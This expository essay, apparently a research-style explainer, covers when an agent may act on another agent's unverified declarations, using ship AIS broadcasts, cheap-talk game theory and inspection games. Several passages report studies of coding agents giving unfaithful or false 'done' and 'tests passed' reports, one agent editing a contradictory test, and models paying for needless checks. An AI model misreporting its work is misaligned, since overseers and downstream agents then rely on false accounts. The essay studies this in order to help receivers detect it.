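# When an AI agent may act on another agent's declared identity, status or intent without checking it

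## What can an agent declare, and how can a declaration be false?

A *declaration* is a message in which an agent states its own identity, status or intent. An agent here is a vessel, vehicle or program that acts with some independence. Ships, aircraft, road vehicles and software agents routinely make declarations, and other machines act on them. For example, a tanker broadcasts its name and position by radio, and a program that writes software finishes a job and reports that the tests passed. *Reliance* begins when a receiver chooses an action that would be wrong or harmful if the declaration were false. A ship relies on another vessel's "at anchor" declaration when it uses it to steer, but a harbour computer that only stores the declaration in a database has not yet relied on it.

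### Identity, status and intent

A declaration of identity identifies the sender, for example by a ship's registration number, a program's name or the name of the company that runs it. Evidence for the declaration has to tie the message to the holder of that name or number. A registry entry, a cryptographic signature or the name on a hull can do part of this, but a self-description alone can't. An Agent Card, the document in which a software agent lists its identity and skills for other agents, starts out as a self-description.

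A declaration of status describes the sender's current state, such as its position, its condition or a task it has finished. An outsider can check some of this. Radar will show whether a ship is where it reports to be, and anyone with a copy of the code can rerun the tests. Other facts leave traces only inside the sender, such as a failed steering gear or the order in which a program ran its commands. To check those, the receiver needs records that the sender could not edit. A true declaration of status can also become false within minutes.

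Unlike a declaration of identity or status, a declaration of intent such as "I will turn to port in two minutes" describes nothing that already exists outside the sender, so radar cannot show it to be false when it is announced. The sender's sincerity also doesn't settle whether the turn will happen, since an honest captain may change his mind and a dishonest one may make the turn after all because it suits him. A receiver can gather indirect evidence by checking whether the ship is able to make the turn, whether it has begun to, and how often the sender has kept its word. The direct test is *conformance monitoring*, which compares what an agent does with the intent it declared. It gives a result only as the action unfolds, which may be too late for a receiver who has to act first.

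*Authentication* establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It is easy to confuse with *verification*, which compares the message's content with evidence that the sender does not control. A bank can authenticate the signature on a loan application without knowing whether the stated income is true.

### What a ship's broadcast contains

Ships announce their identity, status and intent by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has a long record of mistakes. Since the end of 2004, all passenger ships, ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and cargo ships of 500 or more on other voyages have had to carry it, according to *Automatic identification system (AIS) inaccuracies led to fatalities*, a safety notice from IMCA, a marine contractors' association. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping,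 divides the AIS fields into three groups in its *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024).

| Group | Fields | Who or what supplies the value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Ship's number, call sign, name, type, length and beam, antenna location | A person, who needs a password to change it later | 6 minutes |
| Dynamic | Position, time, course, speed, heading, rate of turn | Sensors such as the satellite receiver, speed log and gyrocompass | 2 seconds to 3 minutes |
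| Dynamic | Navigational status ("at anchor", "moored", "under way using engine") | An officer, by hand | As for position |
| Voyage | Draught, hazardous cargo, destination, estimated time of arrival | An officer, by hand | 6 minutes |

Most static fields are declarations of identity. Destination, arrival time and the optional route plan are declarations of intent. IMO lists navigational status among the sensor readings but marks it "manual input", whereas Professional Mariner's *Coast Guard*, a report on US Coast Guard advice, counts it as voyage data that the crew must keep up to date. A receiver gets the status in the same stream as fresh sensor readings, but it is only as current as the crew's last update.

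The status field also helps determine how often a ship reports its position. Under the International Telecommunication Union's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), a ship under way at up to 14 knots on a steady course sends its position every 10 seconds. A ship whose status is "at anchor" or "moored", and whose speed stays at or below 3 knots, sends it every 3 minutes, in which it could drift about 280 metres at 3 knots. So if a slowly drifting ship wrongly declares itself "at anchor", it also sends fewer of the position reports that might have revealed the error. One exception applies when a ship "at anchor" slides steadily in a direction more than 90 degrees off its heading, as it would if it were dragging its anchor. The interval then drops back to 10 seconds. If there is no speed reading, the declared status alone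 determines the interval.

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading for port at 12 knots. Its AIS receiver shows a vessel two nautical miles ahead, with a name, an identity number, a speed near zero and the status "at anchor". The planned course clears that vessel by a few hundred metres. The ship has ten minutes to decide whether to hold its course, during which a properly anchored vessel sends three or four position reports. If the status is true, holding course is sensible, and a needless swerve in a busy approach would add risk. If the vessel is getting under way, or isn't at its reported position, holding course may end in a collision.

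### "Payment approved", "tests passed"

Software agents make the same sorts of statement in ordinary sentences. A purchasing agent sends "payment approved" and a warehouse agent releases the goods, though it could have checked with the bank. A coding agent writes "tests passed" and the next agent builds on the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled such reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. "Unfaithful" covers claims that went beyond the evidence as well as claims the records contradict, so 37% is not a rate of outright falsehood or lying. It is still high, given that the next agent may rely on the report alone.

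Many of these claims followed real work. In one case the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the merge request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the request did not receive the changes.

An accurate "tests passed" can mislead too. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of one coding model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the point where a test run by the agent first passed. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that held the task's hidden tests, yet 28% of its patches in those runs failed the hidden tests. The status was true, but it didn't establish what the receiver wanted to know, which was whether the code worked.

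### Five ways to be false

Authentication reliably prevents only one of the five failures, forgery by a third party. The other four can occur even when authentication works perfectly.

Honest error is probably the most common cause of false declarations. Professional Mariner reported a Coast Guard figure that half of US towing vessels were transmitting incorrect AIS data. CHIRP, a confidential safety-reporting programme, lists mistyped identity numbers, faulty gyrocompass connections and wrong destinations among the causes of bad AIS data. IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026) sets out a proposal from the EU's member states, the European Commission and six shipping bodies to standardise destinations. It gives figures for 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, of which only 37% used the standard port code and the rest used more than 30 other identifiers. Most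 of those other entries were presumably hard for a machine to read rather than false. A signature would not expose a typo unless the typo was in the identity number and made it differ from the one in the sender's credential. Verification catches errors where independent evidence exists, so another ship can check a reported position by radar but can't check a reported draught from two miles away.

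A stale declaration was once true. For example, an officer sets "moored", the ship sails, and nobody updates the field. In *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets*, Kiersztyn, Czerwinski and colleagues (2025) examined records of tankers in the Baltic from 2012 to mid-2022 and found many ships switching to "moored" in the open sea. They also found "moored" tankers with a recorded speed of 102 knots, which is impossible for a tanker. That figure is the top of the speed field, and ITU's coding reserves the next value up for "not available", so a missing or garbled reading is a more likely explanation than anything the crew did. The median speed of "moored" tankers was zero in every year, so at least half of the "moored" declarations matched the speeds recorded with them.

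*Data Processing Framework for Ship Performance Analysis* (2022) gives a test for a stale status. If the status is "at anchor" or "moored" but the satellite speed is above some threshold, the crew has not updated the field, and the other hand-typed fields are suspect too. This catches a forgetful officer, who doesn't enter the speed, but it wouldn't catch a forger, who writes both values. Authentication doesn't help detect a stale status, because AIS resends it with each position report, so even a signed timestamp would be seconds old on a status that is hours old. Yang and colleagues describe a software equivalent, in which an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from the previous build.

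AIS messages are easy to forge. *Vessels Cybersecurity* (Caprolu, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2020) points out that the protocol, designed in the 1980s, has no authentication. An attacker could create vessels that don't exist, impersonate real ships or port authorities, raise false man-overboard alarms and send false collision warnings. A message identifies its sender only by a number inside it. ITU's format includes a check sequence to detect bits flipped by noise, but a forger can compute a correct one as easily as anyone. Authentication would catch these forgeries. Verification often works too, since a fake ship returns no radar echo. In GPS spoofing, however, the forger feeds false satellite signals to an honest ship, which then broadcasts a wrong position under its own name, so authenticating the broadcast would not help.

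When the real sender lies, the message still passes authentication, which may make it seem more trustworthy than it is, though authentication also preserves evidence of who lied. Kiersztyn and colleagues cite tanker operators who use deceptive positions to evade sanctions. IMO refers to this "shadow fleet" in the preamble to its 2024 standard. The standard, which covers equipment installed from 2029, calls for equipment that resists tampering and lets only a manufacturer's agent change the ship's number. This makes it harder to lie about identity, but an officer can still type "at anchor" with the engine running, and only verification will reveal that.

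Telling a software agent's lie from its error takes more than a record of what it did. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible, and logged every file change in a record the agent could not edit. Judged by the log alone, nine of the first 12 runs contained false claims of "done", but in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed this in its report. The agent never hid a failure in 36 runs, but this is a small sample from one small model, and the agent could still hide failures in up to about 8% of runs on the same set-up.

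Circumstances can greatly affect how often agents falsely report completion. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), such reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments when the experimenters withdrew a needed tool and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports also tend to overstate progress. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

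A receiver can reject a false report without settling whether a model can "lie". But it needs better evidence if the sender may be deceiving it, because a deceptive sender may have removed the contrary evidence that a mistaken one usually leaves. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log, which exposes an agent that claims its tests passed when it ran none. This check is reliable only to the extent that the log is protected from the agent.

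The last failure is a sincere intent that the sender later drops. No check can catch it at the time, because nothing is false yet. For example, a ship bound for Rotterdam gets new orders and turns for Antwerp, or a software agent promises to retry an upload in an hour and its session ends first. Before the ship turns, authentication confirms who sent the declaration, and verification finds the ship heading for Rotterdam. Conformance monitoring detects the change when the ship turns, unless the sender amends the declaration first. Crews may rely on this kind of statement at close quarters. The sponsors of the proposal to IMO argue that in a port approach a neighbour's destination and arrival time can help an officer judge whether to follow it or overtake. "At anchor" has a milder form of the same problem, because it describes the present and the autonomous ship needs to know what the other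 ship will do over the next ten minutes.

### What broadcasting changes

An agent that sends "payment approved" to one warehouse knows who will act on the message and can send a correction. But a broadcast reaches anyone listening, so a ship's officer who enters a destination doesn't know whether a port planner will use it to assign a berth or a ship astern will use it to decide whether to overtake. Those two uses tolerate very different errors. If the entry is wrong, the officer also doesn't know whom to warn.

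A false AIS message also reaches every ship in range at once. Caprolu and colleagues put the horizontal range of AIS at up to 74 kilometres, and satellites pick up its signals from farther away. These ships may then all display the same false information, so two crews who compare their AIS displays will find that they agree.

A missing AIS signal is also ambiguous. The carriage rule leaves out many small craft, and an anchored ship that does carry AIS is designed to go almost three minutes between transmissions. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) had to interpret gaps in the signals received from vessels. A gap could mean that the ship had left the bay, that the receivers didn't cover its location, or that the crew had switched the set off while moored.

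A message can also leave out relevant facts. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), coding agents could supply 93.6% of the relevant facts about a task when asked directly, but a reader could recover only 52.0% from their reports. Asking takes little effort there, provided the supervisor knows what to ask. A ship can query another ship's AIS set, but it gets back only the same standard fields, and it gets no reply from a boat without a set. If the autonomous ship's display shows one anchored vessel and nothing else, it would look the same whether the water between them was empty or held a small fishing boat with no AIS set.

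## When does a sender have reason to tell the truth?

A sender has reason to tell the truth when it would be worse off if the receiver believed a lie. Two ships that meet in a channel both want to avoid a collision, so a ship that means to turn to starboard gains nothing by announcing a turn to port. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and gives the receiver no way to check it. Much of what an officer types into an AIS set, and much of what one software agent writes to another, comes close to cheap talk.

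Cheap talk can carry information because the receiver acts on it and the sender cares how the receiver acts. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that doesn't match her ability, she reports her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it regardless of her ability, she'll say her ability is high even when it's low, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

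Even when Sally has every reason to be honest, the employer could ignore her. She would then have no reason to choose her words with care, so the employer would be right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin think people who share a language rarely get stuck like this, because listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### How much a biased sender can convey

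Most senders are somewhere between Sally's two situations. They want the receiver to believe something close to the truth but skewed in the sender's favour. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such a sender can still convey some information, but only coarsely. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports which of several ranges the truth falls in.

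Suppose a software agent asks a scheduler for computing time. The job needs between 0 and 60 minutes, every length is equally likely, and only the agent knows the length. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants 3 minutes more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the time granted and the time it wants. Since 3 minutes is a twentieth of an hour, this is the standard "uniform-quadratic" case with a bias of 1/20.

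Exact figures won't work here. If the scheduler accepted them, every agent would add 3 minutes. If the scheduler then subtracted 3 minutes from each request, every agent would add 6, and so on.

Now suppose the agent can only say "short" (0 to 8 minutes), "medium" (8 to 28) or "long" (28 to 60), and the scheduler grants the midpoint of the range: 4, 18 or 44 minutes. An agent with a 7-minute job would like 10 minutes. "Short" gets it 6 minutes too few and "medium" 8 too many, so it tells the truth. With an 8-minute job it would like 11 minutes, and both answers miss by 7, so the cut-off between them is at 8 minutes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cut-offs at 8 and 28 minutes are 2/15 and 7/15.

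The same reasoning rules out a fourth message. At a cut-off, the agent's ideal grant is 3 minutes above its true need, and the midpoints of the ranges on either side must be equally far from that ideal. Each range must therefore be 12 minutes longer than the one below it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the general rule, which is that the difference is four times the bias. Three ranges of 8, 20 and 32 minutes add up to an hour, but four would need more than 0 + 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 minutes.

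Even three vague messages help the scheduler a lot. With no message, its best grant is 30 minutes, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 17.3 minutes. The three messages cut that error to 7.6 minutes. The agent gains too, because its average loss equals the scheduler's plus a constant.

If the agent wants 6 extra minutes, each range must be 24 minutes longer than the last, so only two messages fit, with the cut-off at 18 minutes. If it wants 15 extra minutes, its messages carry no information. Precision falls as interests diverge because a sender avoids exaggerating only if doing so would get it more time than it wants. The more extra time it wants, the further apart the available claims must be for that to happen. This assumes that the scheduler knows how much extra time the agent wants, which it may not when the request comes from a stranger's agent.

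A sender who would exaggerate everything can sometimes still make a credible comparison. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The buyer learns nothing from praise for either good, since the seller always wants a sale. But the seller earns the same from both, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The comparison could lose its credibility if the seller earned even slightly more on one good, because the seller would be tempted to recommend that one every time.

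### Announcing what one will do

Farrell and Rabin use two tests for a declaration of intent, which the sender can still abandon. A message is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it if and only if it is true. It is *self-committing* if the receiver's belief gives the sender a reason to do what it announced. "I am turning to starboard" passes both tests when two ships meet head-on and neither cares which side they pass on.

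Two agents can both send credible messages and still fail to coordinate. If two ships want to enter a narrow channel from opposite ends and each announces "I will go first", each may mean it, but they still haven't settled which ship goes first. Farrell and Rabin point out that a rigid convention may work better than talk when it is unclear who gets to decide. At sea, collision rules provide such a convention.

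In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann used a version of the stag hunt game to show that a message can pass one test and fail the other. Two hunters separately choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. The table lists the first hunter's payoff first.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| First hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing. If the second hunter believes it and goes after the stag, the first gets 9 by hunting it too and only 8 by catching rabbits. But it is not self-signalling. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets 8 if the other goes after the stag and 7 if not, so he also wants the other to believe it. Since he would say it whatever he planned, Aumann concluded that it proves nothing. The second hunter has good reason to be careful, because hunting stag is the better choice only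 if the first is at least 7/8 likely to hunt it too.

Joseph Farrell had discussed the argument in 1988, before Aumann published it. He found it compelling when a player chooses a move before choosing a message, but thought it was unclear what happens when the player sends the message first. That player may expect the other to believe the message, in which case hunting the stag is the best choice. Farrell and Rabin later accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still often lead both hunters to choose the stag.

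### The laboratory tests

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) tested this on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester. Each volunteer played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", knowing they could then choose differently.

In both main games, each player earned 1,000 points if both took the risky choice (the stag), and a player who took it alone got nothing. In the control game, the safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to play safe had no reason to mislead anyone. In the Aumann game, the safe choice earned 900 points if the partner took the risky choice and 700 if not.

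| | Control game | Aumann game |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements of the risky choice | 85.5% | 81.0% |
| Both announced it and both made it | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |
| Both made it, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both made it, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Choices differed, without announcements | 30% | 27% |
| Choices differed, with announcements | 13.5% | 47% |

Players announced the risky choice about equally often in the two games, but in the Aumann game they broke most of their agreements. After both had announced the risky choice, each player made it only about half the time. That is below the break-even point, which is again 7/8, so the best policy was to announce the risky choice and then play safe. Announcements in this game also made mismatches more common, so more players trusted a partner and got nothing.

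Clark and colleagues ran a third game, in which a player did best by telling the truth about his planned choice, whichever it was. Players mostly kept their agreements, so their messages were a good guide to what they would do. But many pairs agreed on the safe choice, even though both players would have earned more by taking the risk together.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, got a very different result from 162 people in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, and it was a written note rather than a choice on a screen. When the sender wrote the note before choosing, 315 of 330 notes announced the risky choice, and both players then made that choice in 282 of those 315 cases (90%). In one of his three versions, which used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, senders kept their word 79 of 89 times (89%), just above the 7/8 (87.5%) needed to make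 believing them worthwhile.

Charness then kept the payoffs the same but had senders choose before writing the note, and receivers knew this. The risky choice fell from 91% of all plays to 47%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 35% he saw without notes. Groups varied widely. In one, every play that followed a note announcing the risky choice was risky, while in another only 3 of 46 were. This supports Farrell's distinction. Once the sender has decided, "I will hunt" describes a hidden fact, so it is closer to a declaration of status than of intent. Software can easily work in this order, for example when a planner fixes the route and a separate module then announces it.

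Charness also tested whether people felt bound by what they had written, using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 rounds and kept the promise about one time in ten. So a dislike of lying can't explain the stag-hunt results on its own, though it may have contributed when senders had little to lose by keeping their word.

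The difference between the Manchester and Barcelona results makes it harder to judge a message's credibility from the payoffs. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that handwriting may carry more weight than a keystroke, or that the two groups had different expectations of each other. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

The players were also human, and mostly students. A language-model agent might do what it announces more or less often than they did, depending on its training and instructions. The rate might also change with the set-up, as the rate of false completion reports did in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*. Anyone deploying such an agent needs a rate measured on that model in that role. Charness's design would be a good template for measuring it, because it changes the order of message and choice while keeping the payoffs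 the same.

### A status that every sender would like to claim

Under the collision rules, a ship is "not under command" if an exceptional circumstance, such as a failed rudder, prevents it from manoeuvring as the rules require. Most other ships must keep out of its way. An officer can select this navigational status on AIS. A ship that can manoeuvre normally but is in a hurry would also like others to keep clear, and declaring the status falsely would save it time. Aligned interests make a declaration credible only if the receiver's response to a lie would leave the sender worse off, which isn't the case here.

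Other ships may still be right to give way. Suppose that giving way takes 5 minutes, and that holding course towards a ship that really can't steer does, on average, as much harm as a 1,000-minute delay. Giving way is then worthwhile if more than one declaration in 200 is true. A receiver that follows this reasoning will give way even when it thinks the sender is probably lying, so its doubts don't discourage lying and something else has to.

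One way to discourage lying is to attach a burden to the claim that outweighs what a liar gains from being believed, but not what an honest sender gains. For example, if a ship could claim priority only while stopped, a ship with a dead engine would lose nothing, but a ship in a hurry would lose the time it was lying to save. The rule would be unfair to a ship that still had engine power but couldn't steer.

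*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes costs that vary with the sender's private information, as this one does, from "burned money", which costs every sender the same. A flat fee can still separate honest ships from liars if the honest ships gain more from being believed. The disabled ship avoids a collision, while the hurrying ship saves ten minutes. A fee between those two values would deter only the hurrying ship, but it would also charge the disabled ship for being in trouble.

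A penalty avoids that problem because it falls only on senders caught lying. It deters a lie if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from the lie. For example, if a lie saves ten minutes and the chance of being caught is 2%, the penalty must be worse for the sender than losing 500 minutes. A penalty does not deter a sender that nobody can identify or fine.

Repeated dealing can deter lying without a formal penalty. Suppose a software agent falsely marks a job "urgent" and saves ten minutes. The scheduler finds out and ignores its urgent flags from then on, so the agent loses one minute on each later job. If there is always a 90% chance of another job, the agent can expect nine more, so it still gains by lying. At 95% it can expect nineteen more and loses more time than it saved. The scheduler must be able to discover the lie afterwards and recognise the agent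 when it returns, so an agent that can come back under a new name escapes the loss.

But repetition doesn't automatically make a promise informative. Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. If each firm will punish cheating by returning to full competition, both may do best to keep the agreement. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same proposal, because it profits while its rival holds back. The proposal becomes self-signalling only if the punishment leaves a cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never stopped competing.

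A binding commitment makes a sender's declaration credible if the receiver can see the commitment and the sender can't undo it before the receiver has acted. In the reversed version of Charness's game, the senders had made irreversible choices, but the receivers couldn't see those choices and so were no better able to trust the notes. A buyer's agent that puts the money in escrow before it asks for the goods meets both conditions.

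A sender can also commit to a rule for reporting its status. A shipowner could connect the steering-failure alarm to the AIS set so that only the alarm can select "not under command". The receiver needs to know the rule, because a committed sender may have chosen one that misleads. Wolitzky gives an example that can be restated as a sale. A vendor's agent knows which of two parts fits a customer's machine. Each part is equally likely to fit, and the vendor earns 1 on the cheap part and 2 on the expensive one. The customer buys a part only if it is at least 75% likely to fit.

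Without commitment, the vendor can earn at most 1 on average, because the customer knows it would always give whichever recommendation earned more. Suppose the vendor instead commits publicly to recommending the expensive part whenever that part fits, and also in a third of the cases where the cheap one fits. A recommendation of the expensive part is then right 75% of the time, just often enough for the customer to follow it, and the vendor earns 5/3 on average.

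A claim is also no longer cheap talk when the sender can show evidence that a liar couldn't produce. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. If every disabled ship could transmit an alarm record that nobody could fake, a ship that claimed priority without one would look suspicious.

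For software agents that compete for priority every day, a scheduler could instead limit each agent to, say, ten urgent flags a month. Flagging a job falsely then uses up a flag the agent may need later. The limit also changes the meaning of a flag from "my job is urgent" to "this job is more urgent than my others", the kind of comparison the seller with two goods could make credibly. A limit wouldn't suit the status "not under command", because a ship whose steering fails twice in a month needs others to keep clear both times.

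## When is a check worth its cost?

A receiver can't judge a declaration by the sender's incentives alone, because the sender may be honestly mistaken or may be telling the truth despite a good reason to lie. When the receiver is able to check, doing so is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than it causes.

### The receiver's rule

Let p be the chance that the declaration is false and L the loss from relying on a false one. L excludes the cost of any detour the receiver would have made even if it had known the truth. A check costs c, catches a false declaration with probability d, the detection rate, and raises a false alarm about a true one with probability f. A false alarm costs A, because the receiver then takes a precaution it didn't need, such as steering around a ship that really is at anchor.

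A receiver that relies without checking loses p × L on average. A receiver that checks pays c every time, loses L if the check misses a false declaration, and loses A if the check raises a false alarm. On average that comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × A. Checking is cheaper than relying when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × A

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is what the check costs, including false alarms.

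The autonomous ship is heading towards a vessel two miles away that declares itself "at anchor". Suppose a collision would do as much harm as 1,000 minutes of delay, and a closer look by radar and camera is equivalent to 5 minutes of delay. Suppose also that this check catches nine false declarations in ten and never raises a false alarm. The check is worthwhile if p × 900 is more than 5, which means p must be above about 0.56%, or 1 in 180. The table shows how this threshold changes with the stakes and the quality of the check.

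| Loss from relying (L) | Detects 90% | Detects 50% | Detects 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.56% | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.056% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

When the stakes are high enough, even a poor check is worth making. False alarms raise the threshold. If the check wrongly flagged 5% of true declarations and each false alarm wasted 20 minutes, the threshold at L = 1,000 would rise from 0.56% to 0.67%. At that threshold, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine, but the ship should still act on an alarm because a collision is at stake.

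Here, p is the chance that the declaration is false in a way that affects the decision. The Coast Guard's figure that half of US towing vessels sent incorrect AIS data can't be used as p, because some errors, such as a misspelt destination, don't make an anchored ship dangerous.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for agents that register on a blockchain, includes part of this rule. It proposes "security proportional to value at risk", with ordering pizza at the low end and medical diagnosis at the high end. This accounts for L, but a receiver also needs some idea of p and d, because a costly check on a sender that is almost never wrong may not be worth it even when the stakes are high.

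*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter for messages between language-model agents. As an example of how to set the filter's thresholds, the paper uses a score that weights the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equally. The receiver's rule gives detection a weight of p × L and false alarms a weight of (1 − p) × A, and these are rarely equal. With p at 1%, A at 20 and L at 1,000, false alarms should get about twice the weight of detection. If L rises to 100,000, detection should get about fifty times the weight of false alarms.

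### When the answer can't change the action

A receiver can also treat the declaration as false without checking it. The autonomous ship could keep well clear of the other vessel, with a loss of A if the vessel really is at anchor. If A is 20 and there are no false alarms, the ship should rely on the declaration when p is below 0.56%, check it when p is between 0.56% and 12.5%, and keep clear without checking when p is higher.

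Very high stakes can also make a check pointless. With p at 1%, checking is the best option only if L is between about 556 and 14,800. Above 19,800, even a reassuring result wouldn't justify holding course, because the check misses one false declaration in ten. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) finds a similar middle range for an AI agent that can decline to act at a fixed cost. A perfect check that costs less than (1 − p) × A has no such upper limit.

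Language models often pay for tests that aren't worth the price. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test one of two partners before starting work. Testing was worth the price in 42 scenarios and wasteful in the other 32. Six of the models bought needless tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 cases. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have saved nothing even if free. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046.

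Skipping a useful test was less common. Claude Haiku 4.5 did it in 8 of 42 cases and Qwen3.8 27B in 5. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 of the benchmark's 324 scenarios, so at least one current model can solve this kind of problem. But the scenarios stated the costs and the rules for how partners behave, which a receiver usually has to estimate.

### Checks that take time

A check that uses few resources can still come too late. If only half the answers arrive before the ship has to turn, a check that detects 90% of false declarations is no better than a prompt one that detects 45%, and the threshold doubles to 1.1%. The autonomous ship has ten minutes, and a slow drift may take several of them to show up on radar. The longer the ship waits, the sharper any turn it needs will have to be.

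Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built this pressure into a game for teams of four agents. The model under test runs three of the agents, and a script runs the fourth. The team escapes when one agent volunteers the right password, but a wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, one agent dies at random. An agent that checks a teammate's answer pays a coin and uses up its own turn.

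In games where the scripted teammate had a history of failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and its agents had a survival rate of 44%, compared with 1.9 checks and 84% for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody volunteered accounted for 99% of Flash's deaths. The game is designed to penalize hesitation, and the two models differ in more than how often they check, so the gap in survival doesn't isolate the harm done by checking.

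A receiver that is short of time can often take a reversible first step. Suppose slowing down delays the autonomous ship by 3 minutes and leaves enough time for the answer to arrive. With p at 1% and L at 1,000, its options compare as follows.

| Action | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 1% × 1,000 | 10 |
| Check at full speed, with half the answers too late | 5 + 1% × 55% × 1,000 | 10.5 |
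| Keep clear without checking | 99% × 20 | 19.8 |
| Slow down, then check | 3 + 5 + 1% × 10% × 1,000 | 9 |

Slowing down helps because it leaves the other options available, and the ship can speed up again if the declaration proves true. It may also make a collision less severe. If slowing down halved L to 500, then doing so and holding course without any check would lose 3 + 5 = 8 minutes, less than any entry in the table.

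Software agents have similar options. A warehouse agent that receives "payment approved" can pack the goods while it checks with the bank, and keep them in the building until it gets an answer. When a colleague reports "tests passed", a coding agent can build on the code in a separate copy. Such steps still have drawbacks. A ship that slows down may hold up the vessel behind it, and a forger who wants to delay traffic will succeed if every doubtful declaration slows ships down.

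### When the sender responds

The calculations so far treat p as fixed, but a dishonest sender may lie more when the receiver checks less. Game theorists study this situation as the *inspection game*, often with police and motorists as the players.

Suppose the sender gains g = 10 from a missed lie and loses F = 90 from a caught one. Checks are perfect, c is still 5 and L is still 1,000. If the receiver always checked, the sender would never lie and the checks would be a waste, but if the receiver never checked, the sender would always lie. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore checks at random and the sender lies at random, each at a rate that makes the other's two choices equally good.

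If the receiver checks a share q of declarations, a lie earns the sender (1 − q) × g − q × F on average. Lying and honesty both earn zero when q = g/(g + F), which is 10%. If the sender lies at a rate x, relying on a declaration without checking it costs the receiver x × L on average, and checking costs c. These costs are equal when x = c/L, which is 0.5%. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive the same result in different notation in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*.

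If the penalty F rises from 90 to 190, the checking rate falls to 5%, but the lying rate stays at 0.5% because the penalty doesn't appear in c/L. A heavier penalty discourages lying at first. The receiver then finds fewer lies and checks less often, until lying is as attractive as before. On average, 10,000 declarations still include 50 lies, and the number that get through rises from 45 to 47.5.

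Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for speeding and police patrols. He showed that rewards for obeying the law, like penalties, reduce enforcement and leave the rate of violation unchanged. Lowering the cost of a check does reduce lying. If c falls from 5 to 1, the lying rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%.

The receiver responds to the total share of false declarations, so honest mistakes reduce the share that are lies. If 0.2% of declarations are false by mistake, about 0.3% are lies. If mistakes alone exceed 0.5%, the receiver should check everything, and then lying gains nothing. Imperfect checks, which *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes in its version of the game, raise both the checking rate and the lying rate. With a detection rate of 90%, the receiver checks 11.1% of declarations and the lying rate is 0.56%, the same as the threshold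 in the receiver's rule.

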